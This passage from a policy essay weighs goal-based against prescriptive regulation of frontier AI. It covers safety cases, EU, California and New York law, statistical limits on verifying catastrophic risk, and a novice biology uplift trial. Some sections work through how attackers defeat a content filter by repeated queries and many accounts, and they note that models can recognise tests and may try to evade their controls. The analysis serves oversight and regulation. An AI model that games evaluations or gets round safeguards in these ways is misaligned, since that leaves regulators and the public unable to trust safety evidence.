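5. A reviewer checks the reasoning and the evidence, and may repeat some of the tests.
6. The regulator accepts the case, asks for more, or rejects it.
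7. After release, the developer watches for signs that a claim has stopped being true, and revises the case if one has.

A reviewer can object that the evidence for a claim is weak, or that the claims together don't show that the goal has been met. Suppose a developer shows that its model refuses 1,000 dangerous questions in English. The reviewer may accept every result and still ask whether the model refuses the same questions in Korean. Under a prescriptive rule that required only the English test, the developer would already have complied.

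The effect of rejecting a safety case depends on the law. In the nuclear and petrochemical industries, a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a licence to build or operate a plant. A regulator without the power to refuse a licence could still use the safety case later to judge whether a developer was negligent.

### One duty and two models

In an "inability argument", a developer claims that a model isn't capable enough to cause the harm. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases for frontier AI to rely on such arguments, because developers already know something about testing for dangerous capabilities. The main alternative for a more capable model is a "control argument", in which the developer claims that safeguards stop the model from causing harm.

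Suppose specialists divide the making of a weapon into 20 tasks and judge that a model's help becomes material once it covers 12 of them (the figures here are invented). The developer's first model can help with 2. The developer adds 4 more that better tools might let it help with over the next year, and argues that 6 is still well below 12.

Nine months later the developer gives the model a search tool, and the model can now help with 7 tasks. That is still below 12, but it exceeds the 6 the safety case allowed for. The developer therefore has to write a new safety case, even though the model may still be safe.

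Its next model can help with 15 tasks, so the inability argument is no longer available. The developer now has to show that its safeguards keep this help away from novices. Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of dangerous answers. That isn't enough by itself, because someone who can ask 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting an answer through (1 − 0.99^100). So the developer also closes any account after its third blocked answer. The average number of dangerous answers an attacker gets from each account is then

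3 × p ÷ (1 − p),

where p is the chance that an answer gets past the filter. With p at 1 per cent, an account yields 0.03 answers, and an attacker who needs 15 answers has to open about 500 accounts. If somebody discovers a phrasing that raises p to 50 per cent, each account yields three answers and five accounts are enough. The model is the same as before, but the safety case has collapsed.

| | First model | Next model |
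|---|---|---|
| Main claim | It can't give material help | It could, but safeguards prevent this |
| Evidence | Tests on the 20 tasks, and specialists' views on how many matter | Attempts to defeat the filter, account records, security audits |
| What would undermine the argument | Better tools or further training | A way around the filter, or theft of the weights |
| Can the developer publish the weights? | Possibly, if the margin covers what others could add | No, because anyone could run the model without the filter |

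The law's wording is the same for both models, but the second model needs a different kind of evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024) that a failed attack counts as evidence for a safeguard only if the attackers were skilled and had good reason to try. The developer must therefore also argue that its testers were skilled and motivated. The test conditions matter too, because testers who may ask each question only once would find the 99 per cent filter very reliable, while real attackers would keep trying.

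In 2024, AISI thought that capability tests were sufficient for the models of the time, at least for certain severe risks such as an irreversible loss of human control, but that nobody could yet write a full safety case for much more advanced models. Buhl and colleagues agreed that the methods for making the arguments those models would need were immature. Some of the easier arguments, which rely on capability tests, have since become harder to make because frontier models have saturated tests such as ExploitBench.

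Buhl and colleagues think a developer that can't produce an adequate case shouldn't release a sufficiently advanced system. A goal-based duty would then amount to a ban until somebody invents a better safeguard. The ban follows from the goal, but it would put a regulator under great pressure to accept a weak argument. Specialists may also disagree about which arguments are weak. AISI reports wide disagreement among researchers about whether capable models will try to subvert their safeguards, so two competent reviewers could reach opposite verdicts on the same case.

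When a law names a test, officials have to notice when the test stops working. A goal-based duty shifts that job to the developer, which has to notice when its argument that it meets the goal no longer holds. The developer is better placed to do this because it has the model and the usage records, but it also has less reason to look, since finding out that the model can help with a twelfth task could delay a release.

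### What EU law requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied to developers of models with systemic risk since August 2025. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* includes two duties. The first requires a process. Developers must evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and try to break them. The second is closer to requiring an outcome, since developers must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. But mitigating a risk only means reducing it, and this wording doesn't specify by how much.

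*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further. Signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model. This is the clearest outcome duty in the European texts, although the developer sets the criteria for "acceptable". The Code resembles the proposals in the papers by Schuett and by Buhl, which isn't surprising because Anderljung co-wrote those papers and was a vice-chair of one of the Code's drafting groups.

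The Code leaves most of the means open. It lists eight kinds of safety measure, including filtering the training data and restricting access to vetted users, but only as examples. The measures a developer chooses must be appropriate and robust enough against attack. The Code is more prescriptive about security. It lists specific measures, and a developer that departs from them must achieve the same objectives in another way.

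The European Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. Under Article 55, a developer that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, so it isn't a complete safe harbour.

Before release, signatories must write a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable. This is close to a safety case, though the Code doesn't use the term. They must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In the biological example, the developer would have to write down in advance that a model able to help with more than 6 tasks needs a new justification. That would make it harder for the developer to claim later that it hadn't noticed the change.

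Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to think something has materially undermined the justification. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computation during use. If a signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. Signatories must also send an update on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

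A developer doesn't need the EU's AI Office to approve the report before releasing a model. The Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer acting in good faith may send the full version up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim one. The Office can therefore end up questioning an argument about a model that people already use.

### What California and New York require

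California's SB 53 requires much less. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of unreleased weights. The duty concerns a process that the developer mostly designs for itself. Read literally, the text might allow a developer to write that it will not use outside assessment.

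The act defines catastrophic risk in detail, but its framework duty doesn't forbid developers from releasing a model that poses one. The legislators came closest to setting an outcome in their opening findings, where they wrote that safety would partly depend on developers "taking due care". An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the approach as light-touch, relying on transparency to ensure safety.

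Because a developer must follow its framework, the promises it makes there are enforceable. A company that promises never to release a model above a certain level of risk takes on an outcome duty, while one that promises only to "consider outside testing where appropriate" has hardly bound itself. The law therefore gives developers a reason to word their frameworks cautiously, and the most candid company may take on the most legal risk.

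The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is very similar but requires slightly more, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten subjects. A large developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

New York's legislators first passed a different text. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul objected in December 2025 that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's. The amendments also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, so more specific requirements could still follow.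 Hochul's complaint is a common one about open duties, and here it led to a law that specifies more clearly what developers must publish, but not how safe their models must be.

### How new knowledge enters an old text

The Code uses "state of the art" in a demanding sense. Samwald and colleagues define best practice as the methods developers accept as best at a given time, and the state of the art as the forefront beyond that. METR (2025) interprets this as a duty to meet and exceed best practice in its example of a framework based on both the Code and California's law. The expectation can therefore rise without an amendment, as it can under the EU's duty to mark AI-generated content.

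A "state of the art" requirement compares a developer's methods with the best available, which may still be poor. If the best known filter stops only half of all attacks, a developer can meet the requirement while the other half get through. The Code partly deals with this by separately requiring acceptable risk. It also lets a developer use a less advanced method that conclusively rules out the risk, so nobody has to use the newest test on a plainly harmless model.

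Article 55 requires evaluations to use protocols that are standardised and reflect the state of the art. These two requirements can conflict in a fast-moving field, because the best test may be too new to have become a standard.

California and New York use "reasonable" more narrowly. Both states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. A company might reasonably write in January that users can't get past its filter. If researchers publish a way around it in March, repeating the statement in April would be much harder to defend. What is reasonable depends on what the company knew or could have known, but in this provision the word applies to the honesty of the statement, not the quality of the filter.

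The word "foreseeable" works similarly. Both states count only foreseeable and material risks as catastrophic, so the definition can expand as researchers discover new dangers. It could hardly cover an attack method that nobody had imagined when the developer released its model.

### Goals can go out of date too

A goal lasts longer than a named safeguard only if the law still describes the right harm, cause and product, all of which lawmakers set when they write the law.

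One weak point is the list of four risks that the Code requires signatories to examine in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But signatories must also search more widely for risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, so the Code can cover dangers its drafters did not foresee.

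California and New York instead define catastrophic risk by three things a model might do: give expert-level help with a weapon, act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a serious crime, or evade control. The Code's list would cover a model that helped a political group manipulate millions of voters, but the state definitions probably would not.

The definition of harm can also become less suitable. Both states' definitions require a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. Inflation would erode the $1 billion threshold only slowly. At 3 per cent a year, it would still have about three quarters of its present value after ten years. The words "single incident" could become a problem sooner. If criminals used a model in 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each, the total loss would be $2 billion,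 but none would come close to the threshold.

Both laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This is sensible when the information is already in libraries. But if people post a model's dangerous answers on websites, later developers could argue that the exclusion covers those answers.

Lawmakers also change their minds about harm for reasons unconnected with technology. California's vetoed SB 1047 set its threshold for harm at $500 million, half the figure in SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts California's test of responsibility with the narrower one in New York's bill before it was amended. New York's test depended on whether the harm was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and whether someone could reasonably have prevented it. SB 53 requires a yearly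 review of its definitions of frontier models and developers, but not of its definition of catastrophic risk.

The EU's definition has the opposite problem, because it moves with the frontier. The AI Act describes systemic risk as specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Suppose only the best models can help design a pathogen in 2026, but much weaker ones can do it by 2029. On a literal reading, the weaker models' risk would not be systemic, even though the pathogen is just as deadly. The law would then stop covering the danger at about the time it became widespread. The EU could avoid this by interpreting the definition in light of its purpose, as signatories to the Code have agreed to do with their own commitments.

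Attackers change as well. The Code requires developers to plan for outside attackers at least as capable as a group of about ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to €1 million. If AI agents let one person do the work of those ten, an ordinary criminal could be as capable as that group, and a serious group would be far stronger. Developers must also consider other attackers they expect, but the minimum will need revision.

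The Code's most important assumption may be that the model is the right thing to regulate. Its safety chapter covers models rather than complete AI systems, although signatories should consider the software around a model and the computation available to it. This works reasonably well when one company builds both the model and the software. If another firm combines models from three developers, each developer can make a good case that its own model is safe, but nobody makes that case for the combination.

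California and New York require a public report for each new frontier model and each substantially modified version. If a model kept learning after release and its weights changed every day, it would be unclear when a new version began. For now, each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a modification is substantial, so the company itself decides when it must publish a new report.

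### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

A law can require that risk be acceptable without stating how much risk that is. Under the Code, developers are the first to decide this. For each of the Code's four listed risks, a signatory must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The signatory must then explain how it uses these levels to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and must add a safety margin.

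Suppose two developers are subject to the same goal, but one accepts a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event with 1,000 deaths, and the other accepts one in ten thousand. Both can write a clear justification. If 15 models met the stricter criterion exactly, the public could expect such an event about once in 670,000 years, compared with once in 670 years under the looser one. The looser criterion would expose the public to a thousand times as much risk, even though the goal is worded the same.

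Regulators usually set the objective in industries that use safety cases, according to Buhl and colleagues. Many divide risk into three bands. Above an upper limit the risk is unacceptable, and below a lower limit the operator needn't reduce it further. In between, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so its duty grows as better safeguards become affordable. Other objectives are comparative, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver.

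Choosing a number is a political decision, because it concerns how much danger the public should bear in return for the benefits of AI. Developers know more than legislators about how to reduce the danger, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much of it other people should accept. A goal without a number postpones this decision until a regulator reviews a particular model, and by then a company may have spent a great deal on it. (Whether anyone could verify that a model meets such a number is a separate difficulty.)

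### Has freedom over means produced better safeguards?

Supporters of goal-based duties expect developers to invent better safety methods when the law doesn't prescribe old ones. The evidence for this is thin, partly because the laws are new. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) predicted that the Code would probably make companies' practices safer, but it appeared within days of the final text, too early to report results.

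Developers who were free to choose their methods invented Constitutional AI and direct preference optimisation before Article 55 applied to anyone. Since these developers had no goal-based duty, their inventions don't show that such a duty encourages invention. California's legislators likewise found that the major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily.

Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence from older industries that safety cases work, and note that such evidence is hard to produce. Most practitioners consider them effective, but they may not be neutral, since they write or review safety cases for a living. Critics argue that an adequate case is so hard to write and review that the method gives false assurance.

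The reports that signatories send to the AI Office could eventually provide better evidence, because developers must describe their safeguards and the limits of each. Researchers could try the same attacks on models from before and after the duties began, and on models from developers the duties don't cover. They would still have to separate the law's effect from that of commercial pressure, since companies also improve safeguards to protect customers and avoid scandals.

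## Can compliance with a safety outcome be verified when catastrophic risk cannot be measured?

Suppose a regulator adopts the looser of the two criteria in the earlier example, which allows a developer to release a model only if its yearly chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten thousand. The developer submits a safety case claiming that its model meets this limit. The regulator must then decide whether the claim is true, but no instrument or experiment can measure that chance.

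### What a regulator has to be able to measure

Coglianese and Lazer point out that performance-based regulation requires a government that can monitor and assess the results it asks for, and they count accurate prediction as a form of assessment. For example, officials can calculate how much carbon dioxide a factory emits from the coal it burns, without a detector on every chimney, because chemistry fixes how much gas a tonne of coal produces. Nobody knows of a similar law that connects a model's test scores with the number of deaths it would cause.

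*Performance-Based Regulation* reports that workshop participants made the same distinction between harms that happen regularly, such as factory pollution, and rare catastrophes, such as nuclear accidents. Regulators can measure regular harms but have to predict catastrophes. For a reactor, engineers can base the prediction on records of how often pumps and valves fail. A catastrophe caused by frontier AI would be unprecedented as well as rare, so there are no such records.

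Companies sometimes evade outcome requirements even when the outcome is easy to measure. Coglianese's essay *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) gives the example of Volkswagen, which evaded American limits on nitrogen oxides for seven years. Its cars ran software that recognised the official test and reduced emissions while it lasted. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the open road. Frontier models can also recognise tests, but a regulator who suspected a misleading result could not measure the risk of catastrophe directly.

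### How long would a direct test take?

The simplest evidence about a rare event is a long record without one. If each trial has a probability p of ending in catastrophe, the chance of getting through n independent trials without one is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that would have given such a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest value they can't rule out is the solution of

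(1 − p)^n = 0.05,

which is close to p = 3/n when n is large. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.) Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Here a trial is one system in use for one year, or a system-year. The table shows how many system-years without a catastrophe would be needed to support different claims, and how long that would take with 15 models in use at once.

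| Claimed yearly risk per model | System-years needed | Time with 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 20 years |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,000 years |
| Below 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 2 million years |

Fifteen models that operate for two years without a catastrophe provide only 30 system-years of evidence. That record rules out only risks above about 10 per cent a year, which is a thousand times the regulator's limit.

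Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help, because how much a safety record can show about yearly risk depends on the length of time it covers. If a model has a billion conversations in a day and none leads to catastrophe, the risk per conversation is probably below three in a billion. But at a billion conversations a day, that still allows a rate of up to three catastrophes a day.

The test would also reject many models that are safe enough. A model with half the permitted risk would have a 78 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe during the 30,000 system-years.

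Engineers faced this problem long before frontier AI. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Observing a single failure would take more than a million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

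Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined the possible shortcut of fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. For one experimental program, the trend would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

They found one exception. If a system receives only one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing for the same level of reliability takes about 16 days. AI developers can also run a model through years' worth of conversations in a short time. But these simulations show only what the model writes. Whether its answers lead to a catastrophe depends on what people do with them, and no simulation can reliably speed that up.

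*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached a similar conclusion. In one set of data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so each later repair takes longer and improves reliability less. Combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice, helped somewhat, but not enough to demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, an international standard for safety-related systems also states that such levels are very hard to demonstrate by probabilistic testing.

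Littlewood and Strigini thought a requirement could be meaningful even if nobody could verify it. The usual limit for airliners was one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. A strict limit for frontier AI could likewise be sensible but hard to test.

The rule of three counts only the clean record as evidence, but people often know more than that. We can be confident that a spelling checker won't cause a pandemic without 30,000 years of experience, because we understand what it can do. An inability argument for a weak model relies on the same kind of knowledge, so it gets harder to make as models improve.

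### Changing models and attackers

The 30,000 system-years count as evidence only if the system and its use stay the same, and developers replace frontier models within months. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the fault could make the system. Engineers can regain confidence only by running the repaired software for a long time. A newly trained model differs from its predecessor far more than repaired software does from the original. The predecessor's clean record may therefore be weak evidence that the new model is safe, especially if the new model can do something dangerous that the old one couldn't.

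A record from one setting also doesn't transfer to another. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Likewise, a model's record in a chat window doesn't show how safe it would be with access to a company's computers.

Attackers make a model's failure rate harder to estimate than that of aircraft software dealing with difficult weather, because they search for inputs that make the model fail and can share what they find. If a way around the safeguards works on one copy of a model, it probably works on every copy, so 10,000 copies don't provide 10,000 independent trials. The risk also changes as attackers learn. Butler and Finelli observe that a changing failure rate requires even more testing, because testers have to estimate it separately for each period. Even a year without a catastrophe may not show that the safeguards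 work, since it's possible that no competent attacker tried to cause one.

### What did the trial with novices find?

Regulators therefore need indirect evidence. Capability tests provide some, but they go out of date, and they are better at measuring what a model knows than what a person can do with its help. A controlled trial of people using the model comes closer to measuring the real danger.

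*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus and received safety training but no scientific guidance. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

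The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

The result would not settle whether these models met the performance standard in the table of four wordings, which allowed an increase of at most 5 percentage points. The measured difference was about −1.4 points, and by a rough calculation its 95 per cent range runs from −9 to +6. The models would comply if the limit applied to the measured difference but fail if it applied to the top of the range.

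Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI had raised the success rate from about 7 to 12 per cent, a trial of this size would probably have missed it.

Some other results suggest the models did help. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with AI also succeeded about six days earlier in that task, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis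 after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists. It leaves several other things unknown:

- **Newer models.** The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues mention newer tools for biology that make fewer errors.
- **Skilled users.** Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine.
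- **The complete project.** The researchers provided the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project.
- **Exceptional people.** The trial measured the average effect on volunteers, most of them undergraduates, but a catastrophe might take only one unusually able and determined person.

Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial. It was consulted on some aspects of the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance.

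### Risk models and expert judgement

A risk model breaks a catastrophe into steps and estimates the probability of each. For a biological attack, it might multiply the number of people who would try each year by the chance that one of them gets past the safeguards, the chance that this person then makes the weapon, and the chance that the weapon kills at least 1,000 people.

Suppose the estimates multiply to 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half the permitted risk. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the result could easily be wrong by a factor of nine (3^√4). The true risk could be anywhere from about 1 in 180,000 to 1 in 2,200. The regulator's limit of 1 in 10,000 lies inside that range, so the estimate can't show whether the developer complies.

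A risk model is still useful for finding which estimate matters most. Some participants in the *Performance-Based Regulation* workshop thought formal risk assessment was most valuable when data were scarce, because officials have to deal with the uncertainty anyway. Another participant worried about "legitimate self-delusion", in which a company sincerely interprets its data in its own favor. Outsiders might not notice, because the more complex a model is, the fewer people can challenge it.

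Many of the estimates have to come from experts, and the novice trial offers a rare check on how accurate they are. In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. They overestimated both rates, and the 15-point difference they expected didn't appear. Experts also underestimated beginners: Hong and colleagues had expected them to find growing cells difficult, since people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI managed it.

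These errors don't make expert opinion worthless, and overestimating a danger is safer than underestimating it. But these experts could check their predictions within months, while experts who estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened may never learn how accurate their estimates were.

### Two developers near a threshold

Developers already have to make such judgements under their own safety policies. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

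In August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the company's highest level of cyber capability. The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. On 1 September it classified the model as Critical, and two days later it began a limited release. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

The two statements treat uncertainty differently. Anthropic reached a conclusion about which side of the threshold its model was on. OpenAI's first statement required less evidence, because a company can truthfully say that it can't rule something out even if it doesn't know how likely it is. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its model has crossed a threshold. The developer would need extra safeguards under a law that requires them unless it can rule out a crossing, but not under a law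 that requires them only when a crossing is more likely than not.

The thresholds concern different dangers, so they don't show that OpenAI is the more cautious company. Developers can also observe a model attacking test computers much more directly than they can observe it helping someone in a laboratory. But a law that requires "acceptable" risk without specifying how to treat uncertainty would let each company decide how to treat it.

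### Two cases where open goals went wrong

New Zealand's building code shows what can happen when officials must approve a product years before they can observe the outcome. In the early 1990s the country replaced detailed building rules with performance requirements, including one that walls keep out water that could cause damage. Builders adopted new kinds of cladding, and inspectors had to judge in advance whether the walls would keep water out. Some inspectors worked for private firms that competed for builders' business. Water got into thousands of homes, and their timber frames rotted.

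*Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2003) attributes much of the failure to weak accountability. Along with the open wording, a change to a technical standard contributed by letting builders use untreated timber, which rots more easily. The case is still a warning for frontier AI. An inspector's mistake shows up as a leaking wall within a few years, and the owner can usually repair the wall, but a mistake about catastrophic risk might not become clear until a catastrophe happens.

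When an outcome is hard to measure, people may also settle for a number that is easy to collect. Companies that test self-driving cars in California have to report the number of "disengagements", when a human driver took over from the software. NCC Group's *Goal-Based Regulation*, an essay by a consultant, describes how companies came to use these counts as an unofficial scoreboard, boasting of thousands of miles between takeovers.

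The essay cites Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, who argues that counts of driver takeovers mean almost nothing. If one company reports a takeover every 10,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and another reports one every 1,000 miles in a crowded city, the figures don't show which car is safer. A company could also improve its figure by telling drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which would make the tests more dangerous.

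California's rule only required companies to report the counts, so this was not a case of a legal limit failing. The mistake was to treat the counts as a measure of safety. The number of successful attacks on a model's safeguards could be misleading in the same way, since a developer could lower it by hiring less skilled testers. NCC Group recommends structured arguments instead of single measures, but it also sells advice on preparing such arguments.

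### What can a reviewer check without knowing the risk?

A regulator doesn't have to measure the risk if the burden of proof is on the developer, as it is with a safety case. The developer then bears the consequences of the uncertainty, but the uncertainty is no smaller. No developer could prove statistically that the risk is below one in ten thousand, so in practice the regulator would have to accept a good argument as sufficient.

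Reviewers can often show that an argument fails without calculating the probability of a catastrophe. The biological safety case described earlier failed once somebody found a phrasing that got past the filter half the time, whatever the yearly risk was. Refuting a safety argument is much easier than proving that a model is safe, because one good counterexample is enough.

Smaller claims, such as how often the filter fails, also need fewer tests under the rule of three. A filter that blocks 300 dangerous answers in a row probably has a failure rate below 1 per cent, and a developer can run 300 tests in an afternoon. But, as with any failed attack, how reassuring the result is depends on how skilled and persistent the testers were.

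A different approach is to check how the developer manages risk. After an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators began to require companies that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse their hazards and write safety procedures. Coglianese and Lazer report that these companies must certify the procedures every year and carry out compliance audits every three years. Checking whether a company has done this does not require calculating the probability of another Bhopal. Illinois's SB 315 applies the idea of mandatory audits to frontier AI.

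An auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, gave the model the tools that users have, and reported bad results to the people who decided on the release. Under the rules on cyber security in cars, NCC Group notes, an inspector may learn little from watching someone try to break into a vehicle and more from examining how the manufacturer chose what to test, dealt with the findings and confirmed that its repairs worked.

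But an audit of process has the same weakness as any management duty, because a careful company can still be wrong about the risk. A company can also have an excellent plan and ignore it. A Massachusetts law requires companies to plan how to reduce their use of toxic chemicals but not to carry out the plan, so a factory could pass an audit of its planning without changing anything. Auditors may also be reluctant to criticise developers they depend on for future work, which was a danger with New Zealand's private inspectors too.

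Regulators can also watch for warning signs. Workshop participants mentioned unplanned shutdowns at nuclear plants, which are not dangerous in themselves but suggest problems at the plant. One agency asked companies to propose corrections after two "risky" ratings in a row. For frontier AI, a useful sign might be how often a model tries to get around its controls. Such signs let a regulator act before a disaster, as long as it treats them as a reason to investigate rather than as another way to score companies.

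### Are frontier safety cases looking at the right evidence?

Specialists in older industries doubt that current safety cases for AI make good use of the available evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise these cases for starting too late. They say developers typically argue that a finished model is safe to release because their tests found no serious problem. They contrast this with aviation, where engineers reduce danger throughout an aircraft's design and test flights are only part of the evidence.

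Feakins and colleagues want developers to begin the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model. Developers would keep a log of hazards, try to eliminate each one, reduce those they can't eliminate, and record who accepted the remaining risk. For biological weapons, this could mean removing dangerous material from the training data as well as testing the finished model. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that only confirms a decision somebody has already made.

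The developer's log would give a reviewer more to check. It would show when the developer learned of a hazard and what the developer did next, even if nobody could calculate the remaining risk. Such evidence is also harder to produce at the last minute than a favourable test result.

The comparison with aviation has limits. Engineers know a great deal about how metal cracks, so they can explain why a thicker part makes an aircraft safer. AI developers understand much less about how a training decision affects what a model will do, and they can't gain that understanding just by keeping a complete record of their decisions. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative methods from older industries may not work for frontier AI.

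They also recommend reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which in British practice means stopping only when the cost of a further measure would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. A regulator can apply this to a cheap safeguard without knowing the total risk. For example, a developer should use a filter that costs little and stops many attacks. But for an expensive safeguard, the regulator has to estimate how much harm it would prevent, which is difficult when catastrophic risk cannot be measured. Feakins and colleagues note that the harm from an existential catastrophe could be treated as infinite. In that case no cost would be disproportionate, and there would be no point at which a developer had done enough to satisfy the principle.

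Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose criticism they discuss, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. He worries that writing a safety case harms researchers' thinking. Someone whose task is to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't, like the self-deluding companies the workshop participant described. A regulator could reduce this problem by also requiring the developer to submit the strongest evidence against release, or by paying an independent team to find it.

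### Does a prescriptive rule avoid the problem?

The people who write a fixed rule face the same uncertainty, even though an inspector only has to check whether the developer followed it. To set the limit of 40 per cent on Test V, they would have to decide that a model scoring 39 was safe enough, and they would have no more data about catastrophes than a regulator reviewing a safety case.

Workshop participants observed that a prescriptive rule can be a "fig leaf" over such uncertainty, since it may be that nobody knows, or has even asked, how much safety the rule provides. A safety case at least requires the developer to state its assumptions, so that others can challenge them.

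Catastrophic risk is hard to measure, which is a reason to distrust any claim that a goal-based duty guarantees its outcome. A fixed rule is easier to enforce, but the difficulty of measuring risk doesn't make it safer.

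## What speaks for bright-line rules?

A developer and an inspector can both tell what a bright-line rule requires, even if the rule matches the danger poorly. Most arguments for such rules start from this clarity.

### Knowing in advance what the law allows

A developer commits money and computing power to a model long before release. If the law forbids releasing a model that scores above 40 per cent on Test V, the developer can run the test during training and change its plans. Under a rule against "material" help to a novice, it may not find out what the regulator means by "material" until it has finished the model.

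Clarity also affects safety. Schuett and colleagues note that principles can lead companies to do too much or too little, depending on their appetite for risk. Under the same principle, a cautious company may hold back a harmless model while a less cautious one releases a dangerous model.

In the United States, developers have faced government decisions that followed no published rule. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, an essay from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says the Trump administration effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Its blueprint for a federal law, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, says the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". ARI is campaigning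 for a statute, so it has a reason to stress the disorder. But if its description is right, developers could not have predicted which models the government would stop.

The best reply is that a rule gives certainty only while it stays the same. If lawmakers have to change Test V every year to keep it informative, a developer planning a model for the year after next doesn't know which test the model will face. Frontier developers are also rich enough to cope with some uncertainty.

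### Proving a breach

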